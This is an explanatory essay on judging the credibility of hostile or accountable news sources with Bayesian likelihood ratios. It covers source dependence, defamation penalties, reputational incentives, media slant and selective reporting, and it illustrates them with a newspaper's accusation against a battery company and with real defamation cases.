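When the readers began with no opinion about the claim, the two that revised their trust were hardly more accurate than the one that did not. All three did badly with sources that were wrong more often than right. Olsson's model can represent a liar, but its reader started with some trust in the source and could not tell ten mostly consistent falsehoods from ten mostly consistent truths.

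Olsson's reader recognised liars better when it knew how often such claims are true, especially when they were nearly always true or nearly always false. But in those same cases it sometimes did worse with very reliable sources than the reader with fixed trust, because it relied on its expectations and almost ignored the reports. Someone convinced that the battery company is scrupulous could dismiss an excellent newspaper in the same way.

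Merdes and colleagues also doubt that either model gives the right rules for revising trust. If a reader updates after each report and treats the new belief and the new level of trust as independent, the same reports will lead to different answers when they arrive in a different order. This shortcut also makes repetition persuasive. In the newspaper example, the first article leaves the reader's belief at 53%. If the paper repeats the accusation the next day, the shortcut raises that to 68%. The belief should stay at 53%, because the paper would repeat the story whether it was reliable and the story true, or unreliable and the story false.

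To avoid this error, the reader has to keep all the reports and recalculate from the beginning each time. Merdes and colleagues object that the result then depends too much on the starting level of trust, and that the reader never really learns how reliable the source is. Their objection seems too strong for sources that report on several subjects. In the bribery example, a joint calculation let one accusation change what the reader should think of the other. But the objection does apply to a long series of reports on a single claim that the reader can't check independently.

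The alternative is to use cases where the truth has come out. Bovens and Hartmann call this calibration, and give the example of testing a dating technique on ancient objects with their dates carved into them. A reader could similarly check whether the newspaper's earlier accusations turned out to be true. A hostile newspaper's true accusations are less informative than they look, because if a is 1, an unreliable newspaper would have made them too. The false accusations it printed, and any it looked into and dropped, are better evidence about r.

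### Several outlets, one source

Stories about companies often appear in several outlets within a day. How much the later reports add depends on whether the outlets could have been wrong independently. Suppose a second newspaper, also hostile and 90% reliable, investigates the battery company on its own and makes the same accusation. The two ratios multiply to 100, and the probability that the accusation is true rises from 53% to 92%. Trust in the first newspaper, which had dropped to 47%, recovers to 83%.

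If the second newspaper just rewrites the first one's article, it would have printed the story whether or not it was true. Its report then has a ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 53%. Five outlets that copy the article also add nothing, but a reader who mistook all six reports for independent ones would multiply six ratios of 10 and become almost certain that the story was true.

Most real cases fall in between. If there is an 80% chance that the second paper copies without checking and a 20% chance that it investigates independently, the combined ratio is about 12 and the probability about 58%. A reader who can't tell whether an outlet did its own reporting should therefore give the extra article little weight. Signs of separate work, such as a new document or a witness the first paper did not quote, should count for more than the number of outlets.

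Bovens and Hartmann found an exception to the rule that independent sources are better. If an unreliable instrument would seldom give a positive result, two positive results from the same instrument suggest that it is reliable, and they can support the hypothesis more than one positive result from each of two instruments. In their model, two independent sources are better whenever 1 − 2(1 − a)(1 − r) is above zero, where a is the chance that an unreliable source gives a positive result and r is the prior chance that a source is reliable. This always holds when a is 0.5 or more, so the exception does not arise for a source that would tend to accuse if it were unreliable.

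People seem to understand at least the direction of these effects. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2018), 100 people estimated the chance that the UK stock market would crash within six months. Their initial estimates averaged 29%. They then read, one at a time, that three economists were completely certain of a crash. Trust in the first economist fell after the first prediction and rose again as the others agreed, as the Bovens–Hartmann model predicts for an unlikely claim.

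After all three predictions, the average estimate was 65%. The participants then learned that the economists had all studied at the same school and used the same economic models. If the school had a reputation for sloppy teaching, the estimate fell to 32%, which almost cancelled the effect of the three predictions. If it had an excellent reputation, the estimate fell to 55%. Trust in the economists followed the same pattern.

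A poor school is a reason to doubt even a single economist, so that result doesn't isolate the effect of dependence. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, addressed this in the second of two experiments, each with 100 people. Some participants learned only that the experts had gone to the same school, not whether it was good or bad. Their belief in the forecast and their trust in the experts both fell. Neither fell clearly among participants who learned that the experts had gone to different schools.

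These studies tested whether people's beliefs changed in the direction the model predicted, but not whether they changed by the predicted amount, so they don't show whether people discount sources with shared backgrounds enough. The experimenters also made the task easier by telling participants about the connection, which newspaper readers usually have to discover themselves. Olsson argues that people tend to treat sources as independent unless they have a specific reason not to, and his simulated listeners do so even after influencing one another for several rounds. That default could mislead readers during a campaign against a company, because several newspapers may have relied on the same former employee or on a dossier from the same rival firm.

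### Back to t and f

r and a are useful mainly for working out t and f, and the simple model can give wrong values for both. It assumes that a reliable newspaper discovers and prints every true accusation. If a reliable paper had only a 30% chance of finding and printing this one, t falls from 1 to 0.37. With f still at 0.1, the ratio drops from 10 to 3.7, and the probability that the company hid the test drops from 53% to 29%.

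The model may also give too little weight to an unreliable newspaper's report, since such a newspaper is unlikely to ignore the facts completely. In *Formal Models of Inference*, an article for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, Osimani and Landes use a less extreme kind of bias, in which the source leans towards positive reports but still responds to the truth to some extent. If an unreliable newspaper would print this accusation whenever it was true but only half the time when it was false, f is 0.05. With a t of 1, the ratio is 20 and the probability is 69%.

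A reader who estimates t and f directly does not have to decide whether the newspaper is "reliable" as a whole. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning about evidence, divides the probability of a false report (f) by the probability of a true one (t) and calls the result a "lie factor", though f includes honest mistakes as well as lies. For the newspaper, with t at 1 and f at 0.1, the lie factor is 0.1 and the likelihood ratio t/f is 10. The accusation is weaker evidence to the extent that hostility raises the lie factor, and stronger to the extent that accountability lowers it.

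## When do legal and reputational penalties make a claim more credible?

Penalties make a claim more credible when the source can expect to lose more from a falsehood than it would gain. This depends on the claim as well as the source, because courts punish only some kinds of falsehood, and some audiences punish an outlet for being accurate. A real penalty lowers the false-report rate, f, but it can also lower the true-report rate, t, by deterring people from publishing true claims.

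### Penalties in place of shared interests

Jurors often believe witnesses they have never met and whose character they can't judge. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins explained why this can be reasonable. *Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004) sets out their model, in which a listener must choose between two options and a speaker tells her which is better. The speaker may not know, and may lie. If nothing else constrains the speaker, the listener should follow the advice only if she thinks that she and the speaker probably want the same thing and that the speaker might know which option is better.

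Lupia and McCubbins then added outside forces, including a penalty for lying and a chance that the listener will learn the truth anyway. Either can replace shared interests if it is large enough. Joseph (1999) notes in *Hearing Voices*, a review of their book, that lawyers cross-examine witnesses in court and that a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury.

Lupia and McCubbins tested the model on students, who earned a dollar for each correct guess about a coin toss they couldn't see. Another student advised them, and in some trials the adviser earned money when the guess was wrong. The model predicts that students will follow such an adviser, and guess well, only if the penalty for lying or the chance of verification is high enough. Joseph thought the results supported the model but doubted it would extend to complicated questions. In one pollution case, jurors asked when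 chemicals had first reached two wells gave a random date for one of their answers.

The adviser in these trials wanted the student to be wrong, whereas a hostile newspaper wants its readers to think badly of the battery company, whether or not they are right to. If the company did hide a failed test, the paper has no reason to lie about it. The penalty therefore only has to deter the paper from lying when the truth would not hurt the company.

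### How large a penalty is enough?

A simple model shows how the size of the penalty affects f. Suppose a source publishes a false accusation only if the gain is larger than the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance of punishment multiplied by its cost, so a 3% chance of losing $10 million counts as $300,000.

The gain varies from story to story. If small gains are common and large ones rare, an exponential distribution is a convenient description, and the false-report rate is:

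f = exp(−expected penalty / average gain)

If the expected penalty is three times the average gain, f, the chance that the source would publish the accusation if it were false, is about 5%. If the penalty is only half the average gain, f is about 61%. Suppose a reader gave the accusation a 10% chance of being true beforehand, and the source would certainly publish it if it were true. A report then raises that probability to 69% under the larger penalty, but only to 15% under the smaller one.

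Hostility raises a source's average gain, and accountability raises its expected penalty. Because f depends only on the ratio between them, a very hostile source can be more believable than a mildly hostile one. If a campaigning newspaper gains twice as much on average from a damaging story as a blogger does, but faces twelve times the expected penalty, its f is 5% when the blogger's is 61%. If the newspaper's average gain then doubled with no change in the penalty, its f would rise to 22%.

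The exact percentages depend on the exponential curve, which nobody has fitted to real newspapers. The formula also covers only falsehoods the source knows are false. If 5% of false accusations are convincing enough to fool the editors, the newspaper's f is about 10% instead of 5%, and no penalty for lying can bring it below 5%. A penalty that also applies to careless mistakes might bring it lower by giving editors a reason to check.

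### Warming and chilling

Readers who know that a source faces a penalty for false claims should believe more of what they read. Hemel and Porat (2019), in *Free Speech and Cheap Talk*, call this the "warming effect" of defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that harm their reputation. The effect may lead to more speech as well as better speech, presumably because honest accusers have more reason to come forward when people are likely to believe them.

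The same effect makes any surviving falsehood more harmful. *The Case Against Expanding Defamation Law* (Arbel and Mungan, 2019) describes a "seesaw dynamic", in which stricter law reduces the number of false statements but makes people believe the remaining ones more. With the numbers above, the two effects nearly balance. When the expected penalty rises from half the average gain to three times that gain, the number of innocent companies that face a false accusation falls to about a twelfth of what it was. But each accusation then adds about 59 percentage points of suspicion instead of 5 or 6, nearly eleven times as much.

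Strict laws also discourage true accusations, because courts sometimes get the facts wrong and a publisher who wins may still have spent a lot on lawyers. Suppose a true accusation therefore carries a quarter of the expected penalty of a false one, and the source weighs that penalty against the same range of gains. The table shows the result, again for a reader who starts at 10%.

| Expected penalty for a false story | t | f | Probability if the paper accuses | Probability if it stays silent |
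|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the average gain | 88% | 61% | 14% | 3% |
| 3 times the average gain | 47% | 5% | 51% | 6% |
| 8 times the average gain | 14% | 0.03% | 98% | 9% |

Under the strictest law, an accusation is almost conclusive, but the paper prints only 14% of the true ones. Readers learn almost nothing from its silence, because it would probably have kept quiet either way. Under the weakest law, readers hear most of the true accusations but can't distinguish them from the false ones.

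Arbel and Mungan reached a similar conclusion with a fuller model. According to the abstract of *Regulating Speech with Bayesian Audiences* (2019), lax law fails to deter frivolous accusations, strict law deters truthful ones, and moderate law is best in many circumstances. Their later paper, *Defamation with Bayesian Audiences* (2023), attributes the problem with strict law to judges' mistakes. If legal and practical limits rule out the ideal level of strictness, lawmakers should choose a laxer standard than they would if audiences ignored the law when judging accusations.

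The table assumes that strict law deters liars more than honest people, but this is not always true. An honest engineer with a house and savings has more to lose from a lawsuit than an anonymous fabricator with neither. If strict law silences the engineer but not the fabricator, t falls while f stays the same, and the remaining accusations are weaker evidence than before.

### Do readers take the law into account?

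*The Credibility Effect* (Arbel, 2023) tested whether ordinary people reason this way. For the first experiment, Arbel recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of the 186 who passed an attention check. They read four accusations set in an imaginary state. Half read that people who made false accusations there, and only those people, were likely to be sued and pay substantial damages. The other half read that this was unlikely. Everyone then rated how likely each accusation was to be true, from 0 to 100.

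| Where the accusation appeared | Weak law | Effective law |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 62.7 | 73.5 |
| Television news | 52.8 | 66.1 |
| Blog | 50.9 | 61.1 |
| Social media | 51.8 | 59.2 |

Effective law raised belief by an average of 10.4 points, or 19%. Belief rose most for the television report, in which a local businessman accused a contractor of bribery. Arbel wrote this story so that people might suspect the businessman's motives, and one participant in the weak-law group guessed that he wanted revenge for losing a contract. People therefore seem to believe a possibly hostile accuser more when he faces a penalty, although the differences between the four media could be due to chance.

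The effect was modest compared with what the penalty model allows. An increase from about 55 to 65 multiplies the odds by roughly 1.5, as would happen if f fell by a third and t stayed the same. A law that made liars likely to pay substantial damages could easily reduce f by more than that. However, Arbel did not say how large the damages were, so we can't calculate how large the increase should have been.

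Telling people about the law may also have made them think about it more than they usually would. In a second experiment, Arbel therefore asked 101 Americans and 99 Britons to rate how believable four accusations were before he mentioned the law. He then told them that the accusations were false and asked how likely the target would be to win a lawsuit. People tended to believe an accusation more if they also thought the target would be likely to win. The correlation was 0.21, so one rating accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the other, and something else could have caused both. For a news story about a local politician, the correlation was close to zero.

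Americans and Britons gave almost the same estimates of the target's chance of winning, 76 and 75 out of 100, even though their countries have different defamation laws. This suggests that readers sense in general that false accusations are risky but know little about the actual rules. A language model has an advantage because it can look up the law where the article appeared.

In the first experiment, Arbel also asked about a woman whom a blogger had accused of attempted blackmail. Participants rated how strongly they agreed that she must be guilty if she did not sue. The average rating was 16.2 under weak law and 52.6 under effective law. An innocent person who does not sue can therefore look more guilty where the law is effective.

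A target's failure to sue is good evidence for an accusation only if an innocent target would probably have sued. Suppose a large company would sue over 60% of false accusations and 20% of true ones. Its failure to sue is twice as likely if the accusation is true (80% against 40%), so it doubles the odds that the accusation is true. But someone with little money might sue over 2% of false accusations and 1% of true ones, so their failure to sue would be almost no evidence either way.

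### Where the law has little force

The law professors Volokh and Bambauer (2026) go through the elements of an American defamation claim in a podcast. In outline, someone must have published a false statement of fact about a particular person that damages that person's reputation. The publisher must also have been at fault, and no special protection, or "privilege", must apply. Each requirement leaves some falsehoods unpunished, and practical obstacles protect others:

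- Public officials and public figures in the United States must prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The Supreme Court set this rule for officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). *Cheap Speech and the Gordian Knot of Defamation Reform* describes how later rulings added constitutional limits in almost every kind of defamation case. A newspaper still takes a risk if it lies about a senator, but much less of one if it is merely careless.
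- Opinions and obvious exaggerations do not count as statements of fact. According to Volokh and Bambauer, courts generally treat "Betty is a racist" as an opinion, while "Betty fired him because he was black" is a claim that a court can test.
- Statements in lawsuits have an absolute privilege if they are relevant to the case. CALI's *Introduction to Defamation’s Elements at Common Law (Until 1964)* gives the example of a patient who sues a doctor for malpractice. The doctor can't sue over the accusation of malpractice, but might be able to if the patient's court papers also called the doctor an adulterer. Other penalties, such as those for perjury, may still apply.
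- Some speakers are out of reach. A foreign website may have no property that a court can seize, and a person with no money can't pay damages. Even a very large award is worth only what the defendant has. Alex Jones, a broadcaster who told lies about the families of children killed at Sandy Hook school, filed for bankruptcy after juries awarded them well over a billion dollars.
- Many targets can't afford a lawsuit, and a publisher who knows this has little to fear from them.

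Insurance also reduces the penalty. Abraham (2025), in *Free Speech, Breathing Space, and Liability Insurance*, argues that legal scholars have largely overlooked how much liability insurance protects speech. If an insurer pays the damages and legal fees, the newspaper's loss may be limited to higher premiums and some embarrassment.

Accountability can vary from one sentence of an article to the next. If a newspaper writes that a company's battery caught fire in a particular laboratory on a particular day, the company can try to prove otherwise in court. If an editorial says the company "puts profit before lives", the company has almost no legal remedy. A statement also has to be false in substance, so the law overlooks small errors. Volokh and Bambauer's example is a report that someone was convicted of four robberies when the true number was three. So the threat of a lawsuit supports the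 main accusation much more than it supports the details.

### What lawsuits, settlements and retractions show

The more often a plaintiff sues over true stories, the less a lawsuit from them suggests that a publisher's story was false. A company that had never sued anyone would be taking an unusual step by suing. But a plaintiff who sues over most hostile coverage would probably have sued whether or not the story was true, so the lawsuit has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

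Dominion Voting Systems' case against Fox News was unusually informative. Dominion sued because Fox had broadcast claims that its voting machines helped to rig the 2020 presidential election, and Fox settled in 2023 for about $780 million, according to Volokh and Bambauer. The judge had already ruled that the statements were false. Messages disclosed during the case also showed that people at Fox had privately doubted them. The ruling and the messages are better evidence than the payment, although a defendant that expected to win would be unlikely to pay so much.

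A smaller settlement can have other explanations. In July 2025, Paramount, the owner of CBS, agreed to pay $16 million to end a lawsuit by President Donald Trump over the editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. Paramount was then waiting for the federal government to approve a merger, which gave it a reason to settle with the president even if it thought the case was weak. The payment is therefore poor evidence about the interview.

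The dismissal of a defamation suit doesn't prove that the story was true. In July 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a birthday letter to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that appeared to come from Trump. Trump denied writing it and sued. *List of Trump's media lawsuits as judge tosses WSJ Epstein note case* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that Judge Darrin Gayles dismissed the case in October 2026 because Trump had not plausibly alleged actual malice, so the judge did not have to decide who wrote the letter. He also rejected the argument that the newspaper had been reckless to publish after Trump called the letter a fake. A bare denial is weak evidence because most people would deny a damaging accusation whether or not it was true. Likewise, when a court dismissed FBI director Kash Patel's suit over a remark about how often he went to nightclubs, it ruled that the remark was exaggeration,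 not that it was accurate.

Trump's $10 billion suit against the BBC, over a documentary that joined separate parts of his speech of 6 January 2021, has gone further. In November 2026, a federal judge in Florida dismissed one claim but let the defamation case continue, according to ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026). At this stage a judge decides only whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would be enough to support the claim. Turley (2026), in *Trump Wins Major Ruling in Defamation Lawsuit Against BBC*, nevertheless calls the ruling a major victory for Trump.

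The BBC's response is better evidence about the documentary. In November 2025, it apologised for the edit and accepted that the edit had given a mistaken impression, but denied that this was defamation. The apology is a statement against interest, since it embarrasses the BBC and could help the plaintiff. It is evidence that the edit was misleading, but has no bearing on the rest of the documentary.

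A retraction can also change how much readers should trust the outlet. It shows that the outlet made a mistake and was willing to admit it, which is why some organisations that rate news sources give credit for corrections. An outlet that never corrects anything may be very accurate, or it may be ignoring its errors.

### The wish to seem accurate

Newspapers can lose readers over a falsehood even when nobody sues. After the *New York Times* discovered in 2003 that its reporter Jayson Blair had invented parts of his stories, two of its top editors resigned. One business executive said at the time that a media company "has nothing else to sell" but its credibility. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) cites this case as evidence that outlets want to seem accurate, then shows that this desire can make their reports less accurate.

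Editors know that readers judge a source partly by how plausible its claims are. Even with good evidence that scientists have achieved cold fusion, they may leave the story out because most readers would take it for a mistake.

In the model, a few outlets always know the truth, while ordinary outlets have evidence that points the right way with probability π. Readers can't tell which kind they are reading. They start with a probability θ that the more likely answer is true, where θ is at least a half and less than π. Suppose readers never find out the truth. An ordinary outlet then has to give the more popular answer as often as a perfect outlet would, or its reports will reveal that it is ordinary. In the most informative version of this outcome, it reports the popular answer in spite of contrary evidence with probability:

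(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

Suppose readers think there is a 70% chance that the battery company hid the test, and an ordinary newspaper's evidence is right 80% of the time. A perfect newspaper would report guilt in 70% of such cases, but an ordinary one that reported its evidence honestly would do so in only 62%. To match the perfect newspaper's rate, the ordinary one reports guilt in about 21% of the cases where its evidence points to innocence.

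This raises t slightly, from 80% to 84%, but nearly doubles f, from 20% to 37%, so the likelihood ratio of an accusation falls from 4 to about 2.3. A report that clears the company still has a ratio of 4 in favour of innocence, because the newspaper never has a reason to invent one. So even without a campaign against the company, a newspaper whose readers dislike the company is more convincing when defending the company than when attacking it.

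The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth, and it disappears once that chance is high enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little bias in weather forecasts and sports predictions, and more in reports on foreign wars or the effects of tax policy. Local sports columnists don't favour their home teams too much when they predict results. On this view, if a regulator will soon publish its records, a source's reputation is a good reason to believe its claim that a battery failed a test. It is a weaker reason to believe the source's claim that the company has a "culture of secrecy", because later events are unlikely to disprove it.

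Competition can also help, because a rival can expose a distorted report. In the 2000 election, television news treated George W. Bush and Al Gore more equally in cities with more competition. But the outlets need different owners, because in the model, adding outlets may not reduce bias if one company owns them all.

Readers also seem to influence slant more than owners do. *What Drives Media Slant* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) found that readers' preferences explained about 20% of the differences in slant among American daily newspapers, while the owner's identity explained far less. A newspaper's readership may therefore be a better guide than its owner to whom the paper is likely to be hostile to.

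*Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) explains why readers may not learn which outlets are accurate, even over time. People check the news against their own reasoning, which on subjects such as climate change is only weakly related to the truth. Suppose a reader's opinions have a correlation of 0.1 with the truth and also 0.1 with their party's position. A perfectly accurate source will agree with the reader only slightly more often than chance, and so will a source that just repeats the party line. A reader who assumes that their own judgement is unbiased can't tell the two apart, and will prefer the party source if their opinions lean slightly more toward the party. A newspaper's good reputation among its own supporters is therefore weak evidence that it is accurate.

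### Audiences that punish disloyalty

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, readers want the truth and are only mistaken about who provides it. Some audiences may care more about whether an outlet supports their side. *Network Propaganda* (Benkler, Faris and Roberts, 2018) argues that this was the main difference between right-wing American media and the rest during the 2016 election. Outlets outside the right checked one another's stories, which the book calls the "reality-check dynamic". On the right, a "propaganda feedback loop" rewarded outlets for stories that helped their side, true or not.

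They compared two sets of accusations about sexual abuse. In June 2016, an anonymous plaintiff sued Trump, alleging that he had raped her when she was 13. An article urging the media to cover the case was shared more than a million times on Facebook, so Trump's opponents were clearly interested in the story. But the *Guardian* soon reported that an anti-Trump campaigner with a record of outlandish claims appeared to have organised the lawsuits. Two other websites had already rejected the story. After that, few prominent outlets on the left covered it, and most of those that did linked to articles casting doubt on it.

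The other set concerned Bill and Hillary Clinton. In May 2016, Fox News reported that flight logs showed Bill Clinton on Epstein's plane at least 26 times. Other outlets suggested that he had visited Epstein's private island, although Benkler and colleagues note that the logs showed no flight by him to the Caribbean. In November, a website claimed that Hillary Clinton had travelled with Epstein at least six times. A Trump supporter repeated this on Breitbart's radio show as inside information about visits to the island, and other right-wing sites then repeated it. No major right-wing outlet seems to have done what the *Guardian* did.

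The most partisan websites on the left and right behaved similarly, but large outlets on the right repeated the Clinton accusations while those on the left mostly ignored the Trump ones. This is one comparison from one election, and Benkler and colleagues chose it to illustrate their theory, so it can't show how large the difference is in general or whether it still exists. But it does show that an outlet with a large audience and a well-known name can face little penalty for error.

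Loyal audiences may also punish accuracy. In The Washington Post, the same authors wrote that right-wing outlets that insist on the facts are "abandoned or vilified" by their audiences and competitors. *Propaganda feedback loops as communication rituals* (2025) compares this to excommunication. In 2020, Fox was the first network to project that Joe Biden had won Arizona. The projection was right, but it angered many viewers, and messages from the Dominion case show that people at Fox worried about losing them to a rival channel, Newsmax. Fox could expect to lose viewers at once if it rejected claims of election fraud, while any legal penalty for airing them was uncertain and years away.

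In the penalty model, a loyal audience turns an outlet's reputational penalty for a false attack on the other side into a reward. Only legal penalties then keep f down, and they are weakest for attacks on public figures. The outlet's reputation therefore adds little credibility to its accusations against political enemies. If the same outlet accuses a politician on its own side, it risks losing its audience, so readers should take the accusation much more seriously.

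The outlet may still be reliable on subjects its audience has no strong feelings about. A partisan channel probably has the usual reasons to report a factory fire accurately, unless its viewers love or hate the factory's owner.

State media can face a similar problem, with the government taking the place of the audience. If officials appoint the editors and control the courts, an editor has more reason to fear punishment for publishing a truth the government dislikes than for publishing a falsehood it finds useful. When such a broadcaster accuses a foreign battery company of hiding a failed test, it risks little at home, and the company may have no realistic way to sue. Agreement among several state outlets adds little evidence, since they share an owner and have no reason to expose one another.

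Public ownership does not always shield an outlet from these penalties. The BBC is a public corporation, but it has independent competitors, and courts outside the government's control can rule against it. Its director-general and its head of news both resigned in November 2025 during the row over its Trump documentary. To judge whether a state-owned outlet is accountable, readers should look for cases like this, in which someone lost their job over an error that suited the outlet's side.

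## What can an accountable source still distort, and does hearing its opponent help?

A source that never states a falsehood can still mislead people through which facts it omits, whom it quotes and what it investigates. Penalties do little to prevent this, because they apply mostly to false statements. Hearing the target's side helps if the target has evidence and is able to publish it, but readers still have to notice what both sides omit.

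### Misleading without inventing

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, followed *Bounded Distrust* with the broader *The Media Very Rarely Lies* in December 2022. He argued that news outlets seldom make up facts, and that this is as true of Alex Jones's conspiracy site Infowars as of the *New York Times*. Instead, he argued, they choose true facts that suit them and leave out the context.

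The *Washington Post* article about Lincoln and Marx, for example, called it "nearly guaranteed" that Lincoln regularly read Marx, on the grounds that he read a newspaper in which Marx had published. It also reported that an American ambassador had passed on Lincoln's appreciation to Marx's organisation, but omitted that the message was part of a form letter. Only the headline and subtitle stated the connection with confidence, and reporters usually don't write those, so headlines deserve less trust than the articles below them.

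Readers sent Alexander many counterexamples, and he answered them in *Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying*. One was a Fox News story whose headline reported Senator Rand Paul's claim of fraud in the 2020 election. Paul had relied on a blog that noticed an overnight jump in votes for Joe Biden in Wisconsin. The jump was real, but the likely explanation is that Milwaukee, a heavily Democratic city, reported all its absentee ballots at once. In Alexander's view, the blog drew a bad conclusion from a true fact, Paul repeated it, and Fox accurately reported what Paul said.

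In another example, the *New York Times* reported before the Iraq war that an Iraqi defector said he had worked on secret weapons facilities. A later article suggested that he had lied, either to get an American visa or to help a politician who wanted the United States to invade. But he did make the claim, and government experts did tell the *Times* that his information seemed reliable.

The hardest example was Infowars' claim that nobody died in the Sandy Hook school shooting. One reader objected that Alexander had looked at Infowars only after courts had ordered Jones to pay enormous damages, when the site had good reason to be careful. Alexander then examined older articles readers had suggested. One cited an FBI report that listed no murders in Sandy Hook that year. The report was genuine, but it relied on local police figures, and the state police had investigated the shooting. He conceded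 that another article contained a false history of the Illuminati, though he said Infowars had taken it from other people.

These answers depend on a narrow definition of lying. Learning that the false story began with a real table doesn't help someone who wants to know whether children died at Sandy Hook. Because f counts errors as well as lies, Infowars can have a very high f for its conclusions even if it invents nothing. Alexander's argument supports a low f only for the facts these stories build on: that the table exists, that the senator made the claim, or that the defector gave the interview.

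Alexander's evidence is also thin. He judged a small number of articles himself, most of them from his readers or the top of a search page. The Dominion case, which Fox settled a few months after he wrote, fits his argument badly because some people at Fox had privately doubted the claims it broadcast.

The difference between quoting a claim and establishing it also matters for the battery story. Suppose the newspaper writes that a former engineer "says managers hid a failed test". The newspaper's reputation is good reason to believe the engineer said this. But if the engineer has a grudge, and is only three times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, the quotation has a likelihood ratio of at most 3. It can raise a 10% probability that managers hid the test to at most 25%, however carefully the newspaper transcribed the interview. To provide stronger evidence, the newspaper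 has to check the claim itself.

### Can readers learn where the lines are?

*Bounded Distrust* applies the same reasoning to experts. Some Swedish researchers found that immigrants committed a disproportionate share of certain crimes, and were then accused of scientific misconduct. One charge was that they could not explain how the work would improve integration. Alexander thinks researchers with a more welcome result would have escaped this scrutiny. Yet he could not recall an expert flatly stating that immigrants to Sweden commit no more crime than natives. He concludes that academic institutions may obstruct an awkward finding but will rarely endorse a plain falsehood. By that reasoning, a petition by climatologists affirming human-caused global warming is good evidence for it.

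Readers need to know a source well to reason like this. In Alexander's half-joking Soviet example, the government announces a "good" harvest instead of a "glorious" one, and experienced listeners prepare for famine. Inexperienced listeners believe the announcement and go hungry. After several such years, the inexperienced listeners disbelieve even the announcement of a glorious harvest, and the experienced ones think they are paranoid. Alexander accepts that many people can't learn these rules, and that for them it may be safer to distrust everything than to believe everything.

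Readers learn from an outlet's past behaviour what it will and won't print, but those limits can also change when it gets new owners or competitors. If rivals begin printing rumours and keep their readers, the outlet risks less damage to its reputation by doing the same, and anyone who relies on its old record will trust it too much.

Even without such a change, an outlet may break its usual rules when the stakes are high enough. If the newspaper thinks one more story could finally close the battery factory, its average gain from that kind of story might triple. In the penalty model, tripling the gain would raise an f of 5% to 37%. So a clean record on routine stories is weaker evidence about an exceptional one.

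A reader who can't work out the rules has to ask an adviser, and Zack Davis (2023), in *conflict theory of bounded distrust*, argues that the adviser may be on the source's side. An adviser who says that a newspaper "wouldn't lie about that" may be right, or may want people to believe the newspaper. Davis thinks Alexander puts too much of the difference in people's trust down to skill, when it can also come from conflicting interests.

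He compares misleading official language to a driver's hint that a police officer might "take care of" a ticket. Honest and corrupt officers both recognise the bribe, but the vague wording protects the driver because an honest officer would struggle to prove it in court. Similarly, a government's opponents may understand that "revenue enhancements" are taxes and still call the phrase a lie, because they want everyone to openly acknowledge what it means.

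Critics replied that people can decode a misleading source without being its accomplices, just as an honest officer can recognize a hinted bribe without taking it. One critic compared the skill to using minor-league baseball statistics, which are misleading in raw form but predict major-league performance well after adjustment. These replies answer the suggestion that experienced readers collaborate with the source, but they don't solve the problem of choosing an adviser.

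Suppose an independent adviser would vouch for 80% of a newspaper's true stories and 20% of its false ones. The adviser's endorsement then multiplies the odds that a story is true by 4. An ally of the newspaper would vouch for every story, so an ally's endorsement leaves the odds unchanged. If the reader thinks the adviser is equally likely to be independent or an ally, the chance of an endorsement averages 90% for a true story and 60% for a false one, so an endorsement multiplies the odds by only 1.5. An endorsement from someone who dislikes the newspaper is stronger evidence, because loyalty can't explain it.

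### The same facts, opposite conclusions

*Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* (Davis, 2019) shows how much the choice of facts can matter. In its example, a coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads.

If the reporter decided in advance to report those three flips, whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, bringing them to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. But if the reporter mentions every head and no tails, the same three true statements imply that the other seven flips were tails. Each tail halves the odds, so three heads and seven tails leave them at 1 to 16, a probability of about 6%.

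A newspaper that reports three failed battery tests could have seen records of only those three, or of ten. To interpret the article, a reader needs to know how many tests the reporters examined and whether they would have mentioned a pass.

A source with enough material can support almost any conclusion by choosing which true facts to report. If 99% of the battery company's 10,000 customers are satisfied, a newspaper can still publish a hundred true stories about unhappy ones.

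Davis points out that listeners who know the reporter's selection rule can correct for it. Open hostility is therefore less dangerous than hidden hostility. Readers know to ask about satisfied customers if the newspaper's editorials call for the factory to close, but they might not think to do so if an equally selective paper has a reputation for neutrality.

Comparing several sources also helps, provided they don't all leave out the same things. Davis models a community that punishes people who report more than one unwelcome fact for every three welcome ones. There are nine relevant facts, of which three are welcome, three unwelcome and three neutral. He uses entropy to measure how evenly public discussion covers them. Entropy is 3.17 if all nine facts get equal attention, 2.58 if nobody mentions the unwelcome facts, and 3.03 if each person mentions one unwelcome fact but different people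 choose different ones. Davis says the assumptions are invented, but the model shows how sources that each omit a good deal can still cover most of a subject between them.

### How many matters did the source examine?

Selection begins before anyone writes an article, when editors decide what to investigate. Suppose the newspaper looks into 20 separate matters at the battery company, from safety tests to tax returns, and the company is innocent in all of them. If each investigation has a 2% chance of ending in a false accusation, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false accusation is:

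1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

If the false-report rate were 10%, the chance would be 88%.

The number of investigations does not change t or f for any one of them. If the paper would publish a true scandal 70% of the time and a false one 2% of the time, its accusation about the safety test has a ratio of 0.7/0.02, or 35. Someone who gave that accusation a 10% chance of being true before it was published should now give it about 80%.

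Using the same 10% is a mistake if it was an estimate of the chance that the company had done something wrong somewhere. If that suspicion covers 20 equally likely matters, the probability of wrongdoing in each starts at only 0.5%, and the same accusation raises it to about 15% for the matter in question.

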